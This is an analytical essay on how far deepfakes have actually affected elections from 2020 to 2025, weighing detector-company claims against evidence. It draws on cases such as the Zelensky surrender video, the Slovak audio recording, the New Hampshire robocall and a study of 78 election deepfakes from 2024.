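Later researchers measured exposure better. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) measures deepfakes as a share of posts on each platform and compares their views with those of other posts. Deepfake posts typically drew fewer views, regardless of the account's political leaning, and most of the accounts that shared the most deepfakes had modest followings. A single edited clip of Pelosi can therefore reach more people than a large number of deepfakes.

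### A company that sold detectors

Patrini often described deepfakes in terms that favoured the detectors his company sold. In *Mapping the deepfake landscape*, he wrote that democracies were at risk "without defensive countermeasures". He told CNN that the rapid growth of deepfakes was "a fairly worrying threat for social media", and that even an unrealistic one might influence many people. In the Google News Initiative's *The public face of deepfake detection*, which mentions plans for paid services, he warned that soon "any social media user will be under the threat" of having their images stolen and turned against them.

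The company's own figures undercut the political alarm. Ajder and colleagues put the 96 per cent figure for pornography at the front of their findings and gave the subject its own chapter, though a firm that wanted only to frighten governments could have omitted or played down that breakdown. Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes were going to change everything. And then they didn't* (2021) used Sensity's 4.5 per cent figure to argue that fears about the 2020 election had been overblown. The company's data also fit the view of NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, that the threat was real but "somewhat narrower than is frequently portrayed".

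This defence is stronger for the figures than for Patrini's commentary on them. Publishing an inconvenient breakdown is a good sign of honesty, but a detection company can profit from a rapidly rising total whether the victims are politicians or actresses. The total was also the hardest figure to check, because the company withheld the names of the pornography sites. Patrini told CNN that he did not want to give them more attention. That was a sensible precaution for the victims, but it prevented outsiders from repeating most of the count. Lyu and Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum that the next count should come from a university and go through peer review, and Lyu suggested that the US National Science Foundation pay for it.

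## What happened in the elections of 2020 and 2024

The November 2020 presidential election was the first large US test of the warnings about deepfakes. On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee had held a public hearing on the threat. Its chairman, the Democrat Adam Schiff, recalled fearing in 2016 that Russian hackers would mix forged documents with the real ones they had stolen. According to the hearing transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), he asked members to imagine a foreign state forging a video of a candidate accepting a bribe. He wanted social media companies to adopt rules at once, "not in 2021, after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections".

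Danielle Citron, the law professor who helped coin the term "liar's dividend", was one of four witnesses at the hearing. João Paulo Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, lists her among those who raised the alarm, quoting her remark in WIRED that deepfakes could undermine democracy "by tipping an election". In her testimony she mentioned elections only in passing and spent more time on Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose attackers put her face into pornographic videos in April 2018. Ayyub could not work and left online platforms for several months.

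Citron left the subject of elections to Clint Watts, a researcher on influence operations. Watts expected Russia and China to use deepfakes against Americans, but thought the greatest threat might come from well-funded political groups or public relations firms inside the country. David Doermann, who had run the US military's research programme on media forensics, worried that forgers could fake a whole event from several camera angles, which could defeat investigators who check a clip against other footage.

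That September, Charlet and Citron (2019) wrote in *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes* that it was "only a matter of time" before maliciously manipulated or fabricated content of a major presidential candidate appeared. Their prediction included content made with ordinary editing as well as AI, and in that broad sense it came true.

### What appeared in 2020

After the 2020 election, WIRED asked Patrini whether deepfakes had played a part. "Not really, no," he answered. The magazine published his reply on 16 November 2020 in *What Happened to the Deepfake Threat to the Election?* His answer is more credible because it went against his commercial interest.

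Patrini knew only about the deepfakes that somebody had found. During the pandemic he told Kaptur, a website about visual technology, that it was hard to estimate what share of all relevant deepfakes his monitoring system caught, because nobody had a benchmark to compare it with. Fakes that few people saw could easily have escaped notice. A fake that swung a national election is less likely to have gone unnoticed, because it would have had to reach many people, including journalists and supporters of the candidate it showed.

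The best-known political deepfakes of the 2020 campaign came from people who wanted viewers to know they were fake. Malwarebytes recalled a crude deepfake of Matt Gaetz, a Republican congressman from Florida. His Democratic opponent, Phil Ehr, used it in an advertisement that warned about the technology. RepresentUs, a nonpartisan advocacy group, released two more, in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un say they need not interfere because Americans are damaging their own democracy. The fake Kim urged Americans to look after their democracy, whereas Patrini's 2018 essay had imagined a forged video of Kim starting a war in 2020.

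One deceptive use of AI did draw attention. A 64-page dossier on the supposed Chinese business connections of Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, carried the name of Martin Aspen, an investigator who did not exist. Journalists found that his portrait was computer-generated. Like the face on the "Katie Jones" profile, the portrait only made an invented person look real, and the accusations were made in ordinary text.

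Altered videos of Joe Biden attracted more attention. President Trump tweeted one that made Biden appear to stick out his tongue, which Meneses calls the most-discussed case in the months before the vote. Another was deceptively edited to make Biden seem lost, FactCheck.org reported that August. Neither resembled the forged bribe that Schiff had described.

### Why the campaign was quiet

People who wanted to mislead voters in 2020 may not have needed deepfakes. WRVO's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020), an NPR report, gave this explanation in October, before the vote. A year before the election, the security firm Nisos had studied the illicit market for synthetic media and written that it did not expect disinformation campaigns to use deepfakes widely during the 2020 cycle. A successful forecast is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards, although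 Nisos could have been right for other reasons.

In a July 2020 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Tim Hwang explained that even skilled attackers might hold back from using deepfakes because they would need suitable footage of the target and time to train a model, and would have to avoid leaving clues to their identity. The RepresentUs videos show how much work a polished fake still took. According to Fortune (2020), the advertising agency Mischief hired actors with builds like Putin's and Kim's, and native Russian and Korean speakers to voice them. It also had trouble finding enough footage of Kim. By contrast, someone could use an ordinary video editor to make Biden look confused.

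Paul Barrett of New York University suggested that the warnings about deepfakes had deterred would-be forgers by convincing them that people would quickly expose their clips. Barrett had put deepfakes first in his own list of disinformation predictions for 2020, so this explanation turns his failed prediction into a successful one. It is also very hard to test, because nobody can count the forgers who gave up, and an election with few deepfakes would look the same if there had never been any such forgers.

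Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, argued that the warnings had made deepfakes so familiar that they would no longer fool anyone. There is some evidence against this. Researchers who had made a deepfake of Richard Nixon reported that 49 per cent of visitors who took a quiz on their website believed the altered face was real, and 65 per cent believed the voice was. The visitors were not a representative sample, but many were fooled even though they had come to a site about a deepfake. Chesney, Citron and Farid also rejected Giles's argument in *All's Clear for Deepfakes* (2020), six months before the vote.

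Social media companies had changed their rules. In January 2020 Facebook said it would remove video altered in ways that an average person would not notice and that made someone appear to say words they had not said. This rule would not have covered the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, because she had said those words. Twitter adopted a broader policy in February. Between 27 October and its post-election review, Twitter put warnings on 300,000 misleading tweets, about 0.2 per cent of election-related posts, but it did not mention deepfakes in that review.

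Meneses thinks it very likely that the platforms' detection systems stopped several deepfakes before the public saw them. He gives no example, and the poor performance of detectors at the time makes this doubtful. The winning entry in Facebook's public contest to build a detector missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection.

There is even less evidence that new laws prevented deepfakes. California and Texas had passed laws against election deepfakes, but voters in other states used the same internet. California's law applied only to people who distributed a video with "actual malice", meaning intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. The federal law that Trump signed in December 2019 required reports on foreign deepfakes and set up a prize for detecting them, but did not ban deepfakes. Citron had told Congress that any legal remedy depended on finding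 the person responsible and having jurisdiction over them, which would be hard if a foreign intelligence service were responsible.

Meneses concludes that all these factors worked together in a kind of benign "perfect storm". He finished the paper within three months of the vote and relied mostly on press reports and expert comments, so he could not measure how much each factor mattered. The best-supported explanation is that cheaper methods were available. Deepfakes would soon become much easier to make, which would provide a way to test the other explanations.

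### Patrini's other remarks

Patrini said little about elections in his other known remarks from this period. In a January 2020 article for Luckbox, an American magazine, Patrini (2020) wrote that awareness of deepfakes was destabilising politics "because voters can no longer assume videos of politicians and public figures are real". This is more careful than his foreword of the previous autumn, in which he had blamed deepfakes themselves. But he offered no evidence from voters to support this claim about what they think.

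The same month he spoke at DLD, a technology conference in Munich. DLD's summary of the talk, "Hunting Deepfakes", describes the abuse of AI to manipulate videos and does not mention elections. In June he gave a talk called "Is seeing still believing" at CogX, a festival in London. On 2 September 2020, two months before the US vote, he appeared on the podcast Infotagion (2020) with the British MP Damian Collins and the author Nina Schick. The episode was about how deepfakes might affect politics, but the only contribution by Patrini mentioned in its summary is his explanation of how his company defended people against deepfakes.

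Patrini told Kaptur that disinformation was "certainly a key concern", but that threats to brands were "more tangible and easier to orchestrate". His company was seeing deepfake activity around executives and influencers every day. So he did not treat elections as the most pressing danger, at least when speaking to a business audience.

In August 2021 Patrini spoke at an event held by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Drawing on his talk, UNIDIR's *2021 Innovations Dialogue* (2021) reports that investigators had used detection and forensic techniques in high-profile cases involving speeches and public appearances by political figures. It does not name the cases, though the Gabonese president's address would fit. It also warns that deepfakes could spread false information during an election or a military crisis, but that passage is based mainly on a talk by Hao Li.

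There is no known comment by Patrini on the 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's president or on the elections of 2023 and 2024. His list of talks ends in November 2021. Colleagues at Sensity may have held similar views, but their statements are not evidence of what he thought.

### A fake surrender

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. This was closer to the essay's war scenario than anything in the 2020 election. It failed because it was badly made and Zelensky replied quickly, reasons the essay had only partly foreseen. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a BBC journalist, ranked it among the worst he had seen. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats, told Fortune (2022) that the poor quality and the quick reply had both mattered, and warned people not to assume that later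 fakes would be so badly made.

A president with the world's attention can answer a fake within minutes, but a candidate may find that harder, particularly just before a vote. In 2019, Matt Price of the security firm ZeroFox asked what would happen if a deepfake went viral two or three days before an election.

### The Slovak audio and the New Hampshire robocall

Something very like what Price described soon happened in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the vote. Both said it was fake. Slovak law bans campaigning just before a vote, which made it harder to answer the recording. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with about 23 per cent, and Progressive Slovakia came second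 with about 18 per cent.

Some writers treat this case as an example of how a deepfake can decide an election. *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media* uses it to illustrate how a recording might appear in the morning and "tilt an election by evening". The recording may have changed the result, but Smer might also have won without it. To show an effect, researchers would need to know how many undecided voters heard the recording, how many believed it and what they would otherwise have done. The case is better evidence of a timing problem, because even an accurate detector may identify a fake too late on the eve of a vote. Patrini's company published counts of deepfake videos, which would not have included this audio recording.

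In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, was responsible for the call, much as Watts had expected when he said the main threat might be domestic. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under robocall rules that predated the widespread use of voice cloning.

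It is unclear whether the call kept anyone from voting. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists then at Princeton University, point out that it could work only on people who believed the president was personally calling to tell them not to vote. They also note that the call was a fixed recording, so Kramer could have hired an impressionist to make it.

### The 78 cases of 2024

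Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the call in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which examines every case in a WIRED database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. They sorted the cases by whether someone intended to deceive. A fake video of a candidate saying something they never said counted as deceptive. Parody, translations that candidates openly made with AI, and chatbots' wrong answers to sincere questions did not.

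They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they apparently aimed to improve the campaign's material without misleading anyone. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters so that the government could not punish the people behind the news.

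Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Without them, 35 of 74 cases, or 47 per cent, were deceptive uses of AI in politics. Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most AI use was not deceptive, then corrected this to half. The figure also depends on their definition of deception, since a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date can cause someone to miss the vote, whatever anyone intended.

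They then estimated what it would have cost to make each deceptive item without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. Each would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. The estimates support their view that AI was not essential to these deceptions, but each estimate covers only one item. AI saves much more for someone who wants thousands of versions in different languages, or a reply to the day's news within an hour.

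Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the real obstacle is getting people to watch something, which AI does not make cheaper. They also argue that false stories mostly reach partisans who already agree with them and don't need a sophisticated fake to be convinced. They acknowledge that this applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties are equally able to reach voters. Slovakia's election fits that description less well because it had many parties and a recording came out during a quiet period.

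Comparing deepfakes with ordinary editing is more useful for judging the explanations offered in 2020. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an American educational group, which found that misinformation about the 2024 US election used cheapfakes seven times as often as AI. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. Deepfakes were far cheaper and easier to make by 2024, so their cost in 2020 cannot be the whole reason people preferred simple edits, which evidently worked. Stronger warnings and existing laws against telephone fraud did not prevent the New Hampshire call.

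### What the list could have missed

WIRED's database has the same weakness as Deeptrace's counts, since it leaves out any fake that nobody recognised. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a note that their low total may mean many entries are missing. They take some reassurance from a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. That list had 133 entries, 70 per cent more than WIRED's, though it began in September 2023. Even close agreement between the two lists would not show that they are complete, because both include only publicly known fakes.

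The missing cases probably include a higher proportion of forgeries than the known ones, so the true share of deceptive uses may well have been more than half. The seven-to-one ratio of cheapfakes to AI fakes is harder to reverse. Even if the News Literacy Project had missed half of the AI fakes and no cheapfakes, cheapfakes would still have been three and a half times as common.

Evidence from elsewhere in 2024 was mixed. ANSA (2024) reported a study's conclusion that the European Parliament election had not been the "deepfake Armageddon" some media had predicted. Targets included the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the French politician Marine Le Pen, though some of the fakes were satirical. The study's experts were more worried that voters would doubt all campaign material. They also found that voluntary agreements between parties and platforms had not stopped political deepfakes from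 spreading. One far-right group in the parliament used generative AI in its campaigns despite signing a code of conduct. In India, Kapoor and Narayanan saw more trolling than false information, while AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also describes deepfakes that fabricated scandals.

### Elections since 2024

Deepfakes became more convincing in 2025, and some were carefully timed. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake video in the style of the public broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Meta and YouTube removed it. The video was more dangerous than a parody because voters who believed it would have thought a vote for Connolly was wasted. Connolly won by a wide margin, so it did not change the result. Strano (2025), in *When Artificial Intelligence Enters the Voting Booth*, calls the Irish and Dutch votes of that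 month a turning point.

In the Canadian election of the same year, by contrast, the study of posts described earlier found that deepfakes typically drew fewer views than other posts. This is stronger evidence about ordinary exposure than a single striking video, though an average is little help in judging the rare fake that appears two days before a vote.

American parties also began to use deepfakes openly against opponents. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee posted a labelled deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, speaking words he had really said to a news outlet, but not on camera. The video does not fit well into Kapoor and Narayanan's two categories, because it used an invented performance to deliver a genuine quotation. It is too early to tell how common such advertisements were in the November 2026 midterms, or whether they persuaded anyone.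 A fair comparison with 2024 would need a similar log of cases and a count of ordinary edited clips from the same campaign.
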